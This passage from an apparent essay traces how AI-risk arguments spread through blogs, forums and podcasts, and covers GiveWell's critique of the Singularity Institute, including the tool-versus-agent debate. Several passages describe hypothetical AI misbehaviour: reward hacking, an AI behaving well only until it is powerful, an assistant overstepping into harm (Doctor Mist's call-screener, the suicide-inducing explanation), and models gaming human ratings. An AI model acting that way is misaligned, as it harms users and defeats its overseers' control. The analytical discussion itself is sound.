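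Little of this was new. Turry is a version of Bostrom's paperclip maker that writes with a pen, and it builds its tiny machines by having laboratories synthesise DNA, the scenario that Bostrom had credited to Yudkowsky. Urban quoted Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition at length and called it the best attempt at a safe goal that he had read. In his reading list, he recommended Bostrom's book as the most rigorous treatment and included several papers by people at MIRI. He also named opponents there, such as the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the psychologist Gary Marcus, but gave their objections only a few sentences in the post.

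Other sites soon sent readers to Urban. On 4 February, Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, quoted a passage in which an AI climbs from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's and far beyond. Yudkowsky's old comparison had thus reached a general-interest blog through Bostrom and Urban. In June, Guan (2015) recommended the series as "a perfect primer for the layperson" in a piece titled *Wait But Why* on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Knowledge at Wharton counts Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the fans of Urban's blog.

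Nobody has published a reliable readership figure for the AI posts alone. Y Combinator's notes mention "millions" of reads for Urban's posts on AI, Musk and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no aliens) combined. One EA Forum reader who had thought superintelligence unlikely came away from the AI posts suspecting that it was quite likely, and asked how far other members trusted the expert polls Urban had cited.

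### What Urban simplified

On 20 May, shortly before he left as MIRI's director, Muehlhauser (2015) went through both of Urban's posts almost line by line in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*. He generally agreed with Urban and thought the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book. Many of his corrections are small, but a few affect the argument.

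Urban's most important simplification concerns the speed of takeoff. He wrote that Bostrom considers a fast takeoff the most likely, but Bostrom had said only that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and a moderate takeoff can last years. In his first part, Urban also described an AI reaching 170,000 times human intelligence in an hour and a half. Muehlhauser replied that a mind learns much by interacting with the world, and that for such a machine even a one-second experiment is slow. He added that only a minority in the field expected a very quick transition.

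Urban also presented his own guess as an expert forecast. In a 2013 survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2040. The median chance that superintelligence would follow was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Urban wanted the delay that respondents would have considered 50 per cent likely. The survey results did not include this figure, so he guessed twenty years, said that it was a guess, and added it to 2040 to get 2060 for superintelligence. Much further down the page, he wrote that "the median expert put that moment at 2060", without mentioning his guess.

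Adding the medians is doubtful in any case, because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians. Muehlhauser preferred the answers of the most-cited AI scientists, whose median estimate for human-level AI was 2050. Starting from that year, Urban's method gives 2070.

Urban also dropped smaller qualifications. He restated the orthogonality thesis without Bostrom's two "almosts" and told readers that an AI's motivation is whatever its makers programmed it to be. Muehlhauser answered that most AI programs of the time had no overall goal. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, seemed mainly to follow a long list of rules about how to respond, whereas a Predator drone receives a destination and works out its own route. He expected goals to become more important as systems became more autonomous, because nobody can write a rule for every situation. Urban's claim therefore described the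 systems that worried Bostrom, but he presented it as a fact about AI in general.

Some of Urban's statements were wrong. He wrote that scientists had emulated the brain of a flatworm, and Muehlhauser replied, "No we haven't." Urban also wrote that many companies, governments and even criminals were trying to build AI that improves itself. Muehlhauser said almost nobody was working on that directly, unless Urban only meant ordinary machine learning.

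Urban wrote that the residents of his Anxious Avenue think very good and very bad outcomes are both plausible, a milder view than that of his sources. Muehlhauser reported that many of these people were roughly 65 to 85 per cent confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Muehlhauser also knew a researcher who put a really good outcome at about 65 per cent and thought the remaining 35 per cent was ample reason to pay hundreds of scientists to work on the problem.

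Urban seems to have accepted at least one correction. Muehlhauser had made fun of the phrase "due to something called cognitive biases", and it is no longer in the post. The sentences about fast takeoff and 2060 are still there.

Muehlhauser was not neutral. He ended with a parable about a security expert who has three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. The expert fails because nobody designed Windows for that, and he succeeds only by switching to a system that other people had spent decades building for security. Muehlhauser said that MIRI was trying to do the same for AI and was hiring. In October 2017 he added a footnote saying that people who had thought hard about the problem disagreed about its difficulty, and that Christiano was fairly optimistic.

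### Slate Star Codex

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under that name, had posted on LessWrong before he started his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013. Most of his readers had already heard of AI risk, so he had less to explain than Urban and could focus on answering a single objection.

In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published in May 2015, the objection was about authority. Alexander recalled that when he became interested in the subject, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone other than internet crackpots believed in it. Then Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Musk said they were concerned, and the reply changed: real AI experts were not. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, had just made that case by quoting researchers. One of them was Michael Littman of Brown University, whose view Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic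 On The Risks Of AI*, passed on: predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic. (Urban had told his readers that nobody who was warning about AI expected it to turn evil, so Littman was rejecting a view that the other side rejected as well.)

The first of the two parts of Alexander's post lists twelve researchers, with a summary of each one's standing and some quotations. The list includes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning. It ends with Turing and Good. The list refutes the claim that no serious researcher was worried, but it can't show how many were, because Alexander chose the names to counter Naam's. He also included people who had made strong statements about either a near-term singularity or extreme risk, which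 are different beliefs. The roboticist Hans Moravec is on the list, even though Alexander quotes an Amazon description in which Moravec welcomes robots as our "evolutionary heirs".

Alexander used the same survey as Urban for his figures, and warned that people who took human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to respond. He wrote that 75 per cent of researchers believe superintelligence will follow within thirty years of human-level AI, whereas Urban gave 75 per cent as the median respondent's estimate of the probability that this would happen. These claims differ, because every researcher could think something 75 per cent likely without any of them being convinced of it.

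In the second part, Alexander argued that sceptics and those worried about AI hardly disagreed. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and probably the best-known sceptic, had called the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Yet LeCun thought people should design precautions and set up ethics panels even for a very unlikely and distant danger. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft doubted the dramatic scenarios but still considered them worth some time and effort. Alexander concluded that both camps wanted a few bright people to begin preliminary work, and that neither wanted panic or a ban.

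Alexander's reading of the sceptics is generous, because two people can agree that someone should study a problem even if one thinks it the most important in the world and the other thinks it can wait for decades. Alexander recognised this. He thought the real difference was over whether AI might escape human control too quickly for anyone to prepare at that stage, and he complained that few of the researchers with opinions seemed to understand that possibility. His description of the believers is now out of date, since Yudkowsky and others later called for an international halt to the development of advanced AI.

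On 24 May, two days after the post's first comments, Krakovna (2015) recommended it to the Future of Life Institute's readers in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. Krakovna called it "a comprehensive review" of prominent researchers' opinions, although Alexander had described it as a counter-list. He had also thanked people at MIRI and the institute for their help, so the institute was presenting as a review a post that its own people had helped to write.

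Later that month Alexander took up another objection, that it was too early to do anything. In "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work" he reduced the case to five premises, and *SSC Discussion*, a LessWrong thread, reposted them for comment:

1. If humanity doesn't destroy itself, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above the human level.
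3. Such an AI will eventually be so powerful that our existence depends on its goals.
4. People can do useful research on those goals now.
5. They should start now, because it would be unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

None of the first three premises contains a date, so a reader who expects human-level AI in 2150 can accept them all. The last two are easier to dispute, and Alexander spent most of the post on them. His commenters had compared AI safety work in 2015 to Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945, when his best advice might have been to keep the punch cards in a locked box. Alexander answered with problems that researchers could already state clearly, such as a machine that learns to trigger its own reward signal instead of doing its job. He also argued that nobody would get a clear signal to start work if AI quickly passed human level, or if it behaved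 well only until it was powerful. Engineers have since encountered versions of the reward problem in real systems, which supports his choice of problem but doesn't settle whether work done in 2015 helped to solve it.

### Did the essays change minds?

Alexander tested this on his own readers and published the findings on Slate Star Codex as *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). About three thousand people each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, including the first part of Urban's essay and a draft of Alexander's own FAQ. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation, was the control. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about a tenth of readers were fairly sure whose essay they had read.

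Concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and about two-thirds of the gain remained a month later. The four AI essays did better than the control, but the differences among them were not significant, so there is no good evidence that Urban's stories and drawings worked better than a drier summary. Readers also rated separate steps of the argument, and gave the lowest score to the idea that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year (4.8 before reading, 5.2 after). The same transition within thirty years scored 7.3 both times. Urban's readers were therefore likely to doubt the speed of the transition, which he had emphasised most, although Alexander noted that the argument doesn't strictly need it to be fast.

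Commenters found problems with the design. One, posting as suntzuanime, pointed out that readers could tell which essays were trying to persuade them and might have raised their scores out of politeness. Alexander replied that some people had been confused about what their essay had to do with AI, and that he had skipped the opening questionnaire for half the sample so that they would have no earlier answer to raise. Suntzuanime still asked whether the result would hold up if "someone less beloved" ran the study. Alexander hoped to ask again after a year, when people would have forgotten which essay they had read, but two readers told him that they would remember.

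The objection is strong, because half a point is small enough for goodwill to explain much of it. By another commenter's count, 3,627 people answered the first survey and 2,347 the second, so the one-month result leaves out about a third of the sample. Only 2 per cent of participants had never heard of the debate, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how such essays affect complete newcomers.

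### The forums

Members of LessWrong and the EA Forum, which opened in 2014, can vote posts and comments up or down. Popular comments rise to the top of the page, unpopular ones sink or collapse, and the votes add up to a public score for the author, called karma. A newcomer to a long thread therefore first sees the comments that earlier readers rated highest. Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, had no such voting and showed comments in order of arrival, and *AI Researchers On AI Risk* received 517 of them. This may be one reason a member reposted Alexander's essays on LessWrong, with his general permission.

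Votes on the site reflected what its members valued, most of whom already knew the argument. Careful objections often scored well. But AI researchers who had never read the site had no vote, and members who found a post convincing without checking it counted as much as those who had checked it.

Links also helped spread the argument. LessWrong posts typically link to earlier posts for their terms and assumptions, so authors don't need to argue every point again, and members grouped related posts into sequences to read in order. Someone who asked why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI would often get a link to an essay from 2007 or 2008 instead of a new answer. This kept old arguments in use, but it gave newcomers a lot to read. In March 2015 MIRI published Yudkowsky's Sequences as an e-book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which contains more than 300 essays.

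Question-and-answer threads required less effort from participants. In June 2015 Nate Soares, who had just succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, took questions on the EA Forum. In this format, people post questions as comments and vote for the ones they want answered. Each reply appears directly below its question, where anyone can challenge it. Donors could question the head of an organisation in public, and later donors could read the exchange.

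An exchange below Alexander's list of researchers shows how such threads can develop an argument. Harald K. questioned what a list of worried experts proves. He wrote that many astrophysicists believe Mars has or once had microbes, which seems less strange because optimists about alien life are more likely to become astrophysicists. People who believe in superintelligence may likewise be more likely to go into AI.

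Alexander answered that he didn't object to people who distrust AI researchers as biased, as long as they don't also distrust everyone else as ignorant. Anyone who does both, he wrote, has "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Steve Johnson replied that the two groups could both be untrustworthy, for different reasons. He doubted that there could be experts on superintelligence when nobody could define intelligence.

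Johnson was right about the logic. Alexander's reply shows an inconsistency only in someone who keeps changing which experts they demand, as he thought the critics had. But if neither group deserves trust, a reader has to judge the argument on its merits, which the list was meant to avoid. The thread began with a count of famous names and reached this problem in three comments, but didn't resolve it.

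Another reader, Doctor Mist, replied to the complaint about definitions with a better example than Turry. He thought engineers were unlikely to build a human-level AI in a sealed room and then debate whether to let it out. He expected systems slightly below the human level to be everywhere first, with access to whatever their owners had access to. He imagined a program that screens his phone calls. In 2019 he tells it to put his wife through as fast as possible, and in 2020 he lets it manage his bank account. It could then buy a private fibre-optic line to his office, and perhaps poison the salesman who keeps the phone busy. His guess about access has held up much better than the rule in Urban's story that no AI company connects a learning system to the internet.

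### Podcasts

Podcasts played a small part in 2015. Julia Galef, who later co-founded CFAR, and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci had started *Rationally Speaking* in 2010. It covered science, philosophy and reasoning, and occasionally AI. In December 2014, the economist Russ Roberts interviewed Bostrom about *Superintelligence* on *EconTalk*. The interview reached at least one influential writer within weeks, since Urban's source list includes it and a follow-up.

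The podcasts that people now associate with AI risk came later. Sam Harris, an American author with a large audience, interviewed Stuart Russell in late 2016, the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017 and Yudkowsky in 2018. 80,000 Hours started its podcast in 2017 with Rob Wiblin as host, and its guests in the first months included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, interviewed Urban in January 2018, three years after his posts. People who took up the cause in 2015 could hardly have done so because of Harris or 80,000 Hours, though they may well have followed the subject through them afterwards.

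In a long interview, listeners could hear an objection and its answer together. The guest had to respond to whatever the host asked and couldn't just point to a link, while a blogger could choose which objections to print. Urban's notes describe a lecture that Bostrom gave at Google, where Kurzweil interrupted from the audience to disagree. Bostrom, visibly annoyed, reminded him that questions came at the end. An interviewer could have argued the point immediately.

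With an hour or more, a guest could also explain which parts of the case seemed solid and which were guesses. Such distinctions are rarely included in two-line quotations like the ones Naam and Alexander exchanged. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, guests described their jobs and how they had got them, which was useful to listeners considering similar work. But a claim made in conversation comes without a footnote and is hard to find again unless the host publishes a transcript, as *EconTalk* and 80,000 Hours did. A host who admires the guest may also ask easy questions.

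### What these media did badly

The same few stories circulated for years. Jeff Kaufman's *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017) collects five of them: Bostrom's paperclips, a machine that computes digits of pi, a search for a Parkinson's cure that fills the world with robotic laboratories, a cancer drug that kills its users before they are old enough to get cancer, and Turry. Kaufman, who was active in effective altruism, wrote that he had never seen an example where he could say "yes, I see how that could happen". Critics would ask why the engineers wouldn't do the obvious sensible thing, and then the critics would lose interest. He thought other existential risks were much easier to illustrate.

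A defender can fairly reply that the stories only illustrate a logical point about goals and were never forecasts, as Kaufman assumed of the paperclip story. But then five stories support the argument no better than one, though a reader who meets the same plot on a blog, in a forum and on a podcast may well feel that the evidence is growing.

The dispute over what AI researchers think spread in the same way, and a year and a half after Naam and Alexander wrote about it, it was continuing in a well-known magazine, MIT Technology Review. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni ran his own survey and claimed that it refuted Bostrom's. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the reply in the magazine, objected that Etzioni had not addressed the reasoning in Bostrom's book.

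Jargon was another problem. Muehlhauser noted that MIRI had started avoiding the term "Friendly AI" because it made people think of C-3PO, the polite robot in *Star Wars*. Urban also misused the term when he wrote that Turry started out Friendly and turned Unfriendly. In MIRI's usage, an AI that later does harm was Unfriendly all along but too weak to show it. One of the essays in Alexander's experiment contained a sentence about Omohundro's use of "von Neumann's mathematical theory of microeconomics", and a mathematician in the comments hated it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues more broadly that the field excluded the public by design and trusted long, dense blog posts over the mainstream media. Urban's success is a partial exception, though he was an outsider who had offered to translate the field's ideas.

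Peer review hardly existed. Bloggers asked friends for comments before publishing and relied on readers to find mistakes afterwards. Readers caught many errors, often within hours, and were sometimes blunter than a journal referee would have been, but bloggers didn't have to respond. Muehlhauser's corrections to Urban came four months later on a different website, so most people who read Urban's claim about the flatworm probably never learned that it was wrong.

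Readers also miss gaps in an argument, especially if they like the conclusion. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a later talk published on the EA Forum, the speaker said that his first argument for the work had left out a necessary assumption: that AI would arrive reasonably soon, and before some other technology or disaster changed everything. If AI were 500 years away, the work could wait. He advised his listeners to write down every step of their reasoning, including any they accepted only because "other EAs seem smart".

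## Why GiveWell at first rejected the cause

Holden Karnofsky knew the argument for AI risk years before Urban and Alexander retold it. Donors kept asking his charity evaluator, GiveWell, for its opinion of the Singularity Institute. He read most of the Sequences and talked at length with the institute's supporters. He came to think that advanced AI carried enormous risks, but that donors should not donate to the institute.

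### How GiveWell judged charities

GiveWell looked for charities that donors could trust without knowing them first-hand. Its staff wanted strong evidence that a programme helps people, a reasonable cost per life saved, and "room for more funding", meaning a convincing account of what the charity would do with more money. They also favoured charities that opened their records, and they published their own reasoning so readers could find mistakes in it.

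The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, suits this method well. Researchers have compared deaths in villages with and without nets, each net has a known price, and more money buys more nets.

In 2011 a reader of GiveWell's blog described its cost standard for health charities as a rough ceiling of $1,000 per life saved. A charity had to meet the standard but gained little by claiming to beat it a hundredfold, because GiveWell preferred a well-documented charity with a good estimate to a poorly documented one with a spectacular estimate. Its staff had reason to be wary because, according to GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, they had found major problems in one of the best-known sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid.

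A research institute on future AI did not fit GiveWell's method. It would succeed by preventing a disaster, perhaps decades later, so nobody could run a trial or calculate the cost per life saved. When a commenter on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) wrote that the standard methodology did not suit the problem, Karnofsky agreed and said he hoped to broaden it. It was also unclear whether the institute had room for more funding. In January 2012, Karnofsky wrote that people there had once implied that it had none, and had later implied the opposite without spelling it out.

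Karnofsky also complained that most arguments for existential risk charities were so general that they would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the staff. He thought projects that expect some result soon are more accountable, since their backers find out when they are wrong. This is a reason to be careful with existential risk charities, but it doesn't show that their work is worthless, because donors who fund only what can be measured will miss any good that can't be measured yet.

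### Why an unbiased estimate can mislead

Many supporters of the institute answered the lack of evidence with an expected value calculation. They argued that saving humanity is worth billions of lives, so even a tiny chance of success makes a donation a bargain. Karnofsky replied to this kind of reasoning in August 2011, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*.

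His first example was about poverty rather than AI. In 2010 William MacAskill, then named Will Crouch, had defended the charity Deworm the World with a calculation. A standard reference work put the cost of deworming at $3.40 per DALY (disability-adjusted life year, a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death). The charity spent about 74 per cent of its money on deworming programmes. Even if it wasted the rest, the cost would be $3.40 ÷ 0.74, or about $4.60 per DALY, slightly better than the most optimistic figure for treating tuberculosis. MacAskill concluded that GiveWell could recommend the charity without looking into the other 26 per cent. His calculation allows for waste but not for the possibility that the $3.40 figure is badly wrong.

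Karnofsky thought common sense already rejects such reasoning. Someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit might guess wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If he took that guess literally, he would let the child drown. The reasoning would also encourage charities to announce an impressive theoretical figure and then hide the records that might lower it.

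He used restaurant reviews to explain the remedy. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. With the same adjustment, the restaurant with three reviews would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or about 3.97, and the one with 200 would score about 4.70.

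Nobody reviews charities in this way, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error instead of the number of reviews. He asked Dario Amodei to work out the mathematics. Suppose that a donor, before seeing any estimate, thinks the value of an action follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. This is the prior. Someone then supplies an estimate *x*, whose error is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation *e*. Bayes' rule gives a new mean:

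*new mean = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)*

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance). The new variance is 1 ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

Suppose a donor's prior for the value of each of two actions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an unbiased estimate puts each action's value at 10. If the error in the first estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the new mean for that action is (0 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5. If the error in the second has a standard deviation of 10, the new mean is (0 + 0.1) ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 0.1. The donor should then value the first action about fifty times as highly as the second.

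Picking the best of many estimates makes the problem worse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer’s curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) credits Smith and Winkler with first describing this effect formally, in 2006. If ten charities are equally good and their estimates err by a standard deviation of 1, the charity with the highest estimate will on average look about 1.5 units better than it is, because it ranked first by luck. Donors who search for the highest estimate therefore tend to choose the one that overstates a charity's value the most.

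Toby Ord, of Giving What We Can, agreed with much of this. He wrote that his group had informally adjusted its estimates since before its launch, and that Karnofsky was objecting to careless calculation, not to expected value itself. Karnofsky doubted that the group did what Ord described, and pointed to MacAskill's deworming calculation. Amodei defended a broader claim in the comments. He accepted expected value as a goal but thought explicit calculation was usually the wrong tool for reaching it, and compared it to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth.

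In practice, a donor can't work out from the formula alone how much to adjust an estimate. David Barry, a commenter with no tie to either organisation, tried it with an estimate of $100 per life saved, which he assumed came from the top 5 per cent of charities. If the middle 95 per cent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the prior expectation is about $4,500 per life. If they differ only by a factor of ten, it is about $260. Barry later noticed that he had not adjusted the $100, but his figures still show how much the result depends on that factor, which nobody had measured. Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't state his own prior. He preferred to be open about an intuition and let others criticise it, although he recognised that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants.

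### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is the problem that a tiny probability of an enormous payoff can dominate an expected-value calculation. Yudkowsky invented the case and named it after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. However improbable the threat seems, he can name a number of victims so large that paying appears to have the higher expected value.

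A cautious person might assume there is a 99.99 per cent chance that the stranger is lying. If the claimed value is *X*, the expected value is still 0.0001*X*, which the stranger can raise as high as he likes by claiming more. Karnofsky instead treated the claim as an extremely rough estimate, with an error as large as the claim. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, his formula gives an expected value of *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), which shrinks as the claim grows.

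| Claimed value *X* | After a 99.99 per cent discount | After Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The discount in the middle column looks severe but fails, because it stays the same as the claim becomes more extravagant.

Karnofsky's result depends on two assumptions. One is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error stayed at 10, the adjusted value would be *X* ÷ 101, and the stranger could again win by naming a bigger number. A growing error is reasonable for a stranger with no evidence, but less obviously so for a charity that has some independent support for its figure.

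The other assumption is the normal prior, which makes extreme values almost impossible from the start. Under it, the chance that an action's value is more than 5 standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million, and for 10 standard deviations about 1 in 10²³. If doubling a value only halved the chance of exceeding it, larger values would gain in size what they lost in probability, the expected value would have no upper limit, and a rough estimate would do little to rule out the largest possibilities. Ord objected that the right distribution for cases like the mugging is neither normal nor log-normal (normal on a logarithmic scale). He noted that even health programmes don't fit these distributions, since some do harm and others save so much money that their cost per life approaches zero. Karnofsky replied that a log-normal prior was more reasonable here than Ord thought and that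 most of his own argument didn't need it, but he did not prove either point.

The adjustment is therefore a better reply to the mugger than to a charity that works on extinction. Steve Kaas made this case at length in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, objecting that Karnofsky's toy examples use extreme priors. Karnofsky commented on the post that he agreed with its title, and that a vast possible gain neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one.

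A 2010 exchange between Karnofsky and the philosopher Nick Beckstead better illustrates the real disagreement. Beckstead noted that in some American states a single vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody calls voting a Pascal's mugging. The same chance of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would lower the risk by one in a billion. With about seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives on average, even without counting future generations. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve that reduction.

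Karnofsky said that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he trusted the figures. He worried about cases where he had no idea of the probability, except that it seemed very low. Beckstead replied that people can often be confident of a minimum probability even when they can't give an exact one. Karnofsky answered that he could not set a minimum for the Singularity Institute's chance of success, and that anyone who confidently put it above 0.01 per cent should reach a different conclusion from his. The dispute therefore returned to whether the institute's plan was any good.

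### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky took up that question on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, in a long post titled "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute". By then GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs, a project open to giving opportunities of any kind, so it could no longer dismiss the institute as out of scope. He wrote that he would not recommend the institute. He hoped the institute would either change his mind or improve, and that if it did neither, its supporters would give their money elsewhere.

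He began with the institute's main aim, which was to give a superintelligent AI a safe goal. He wrote that even if its researchers had a formal argument that their design was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked it, he would put the probability of disaster above 90 per cent. The researchers might have chosen the wrong values, translated the right ones badly into mathematics, or built an AI with a flawed picture of the world. Cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice, which the institute would not have. In his experience, complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

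Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, replied in July that the problem might be even harder. He still thought the work should continue, because an unsafe goal was almost certain if nobody tried to build a safe one, and even a poor chance of success was better than that. He added that Karnofsky's objection mattered only if there was a safer way to build AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had replied within six weeks of the critique, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He denied relying on proof alone. He argued that most plausible-looking goals that could be proved stable would still kill everyone, so most of the work lies in choosing the right thing to prove. But he thought human values were complicated, not infinitely complicated, and he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 brilliant people would miss something. Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure.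 Yudkowsky also wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to work on the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. Karnofsky's point was that wrong guesses would be fatal, so the two held similar views of the danger itself.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's most influential objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one, and the driver may follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He contrasted this with an agent, which would make the same calculation and then drive the car.

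Karnofsky explained the difference between a tool and an agent by dividing a program into two steps. In the first step, both work out which action would best achieve some result. In the second, the tool explains that action to a person, while the agent carries it out. He believed that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so they could build an extremely intelligent tool that only did the first and explained the result. Such a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it would not be trying to bring anything about. People could also use it to study how to make a safe agent, which might make all earlier theory about safe goals unnecessary.

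In conversation, some people had replied to him that an AI would have to rewrite its own code and would become an agent in the process. He answered that a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. Others expected teams to build agents in a race for power. He thought a team reckless enough to do that would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so the remedy would be security measures against such teams.

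Yudkowsky replied that a "tool" AI sounds safe only when described in English. The best route across a city is easy to define, but a superintelligent planner would have to work out what its user wants, predict the effects of plans, search among too many plans to examine them all, and explain its choice. It could go wrong at any of these steps. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only by a search through billions of positions. If an AI recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, nobody could check by hand that the resulting protein would fold as predicted.

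Asking for clear and accurate explanations would not be enough. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Explanations change what people do, so a system that chooses them by their results is already acting on the world.

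He also denied that tools were the obvious design. Leading AI researchers had proposed many solutions, and few had suggested this one. He noted that most software acts without asking, from the program that manages a computer's memory to the one that trades shares in microseconds, because waiting for a person is often too slow or expensive. Any design, he argued, would need specialists who could tell whether the mathematics did what its designers intended. Muehlhauser added that if six careful teams built tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

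In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise. He took AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and suggested that programmers print its plan in readable form, question it about the consequences, and adjust it until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only the data that reach its sensors, using a huge collection of programs whose inner workings people can't interpret. Nobody knew how to make such a system pursue something in the outside world, or how to turn its model into an honest explanation.

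Later AI products partly supported both positions. The chatbots that became popular from late 2022 were much like the tools Karnofsky had described. They could write, program and explain things in many fields, but mostly produced text for people to use or ignore. In April 2023, a member of the EA Forum asked who had been right. One commenter replied that both men had been fairly wrong, because AI had become more general than the tool camp expected but was still much less agentic than Yudkowsky's side expected.

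That verdict soon went out of date. By 2026 companies were selling agents that write and run software, use websites and work for hours with little supervision. Engineers build them largely by connecting a language model to a program that carries out its instructions and feeds back the results. Karnofsky was therefore right that calculation and action can be separated, but that separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. Customers want the work done without having to approve every step. A system administrator in the 2012 comments had described the same progression in his own job. He writes a script that answers a question, and once it answers reliably he lets it act alone.

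Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser better predicted what people would build. Karnofsky's advice is harder to judge, because he never denied that people would build agents. He wanted them to start with tools and grant more freedom as they gained experience, and companies have done something like this, though quickly and under commercial pressure. Yudkowsky's warning about explanations also holds up, since users now approve long programs they haven't read. He was less right about ordinary English, because modern systems understand everyday instructions well, and their makers didn't first have to write out human wishes in mathematics. But a system can understand an instruction without obeying it, so this only weakens his objection.

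### How many assumptions the case needed

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the argument needed too many things to be true at once. He thought the institute's theory would matter only if AI made a sudden jump from narrow skills to general superiority, and if the resulting system had a goal separate from its intelligence. He expected specialised programs to change the world gradually, until people had much better means of studying the problem. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

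Karnofsky also doubted that "intelligent" and "friendly" would remain separate properties. IBM's engineers judged the quiz-playing program Watson by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and Apple's engineers judged Siri by whether it helped people. A system that did its job well might therefore also be safe. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between intelligence and friendliness would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

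He gave less weight to other doubts, such as the possibility that a superintelligence would prefer to bargain with people. Humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to wipe them out in many places, but they haven't managed to, and might well accept an honest deal with them if one were possible. He wrote that if these had been his only objections, he would have considered the institute's case strong enough to justify investment.

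Muehlhauser replied that the case depended on much less than Karnofsky supposed. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks and won't necessarily do what people like. Research can improve the odds of a good outcome but may take a long time, he said, so people should begin. This argument doesn't require a sudden jump in intelligence. Even without one, the change could be fast if powerful hardware was already in place when someone found the right software, because people could then copy one AI billions of times. He also said the institute wanted to train experts who could judge many designs, rather than rely on one theory.

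This shorter argument is stronger because it makes fewer predictions, but it is a weaker reason to fund the Singularity Institute in particular, since any competent group could do the research. Later practice gives Karnofsky some support. Companies shape their models with examples and human ratings, and helpfulness has become part of what makes a model good. His doubt about the sudden jump, like Hanson's, also fits what has happened since. But systems can learn to earn good ratings without sharing the raters' aims, so those ratings do not show that the distinction between intelligence and goals was meaningless.

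### The institute as an organisation

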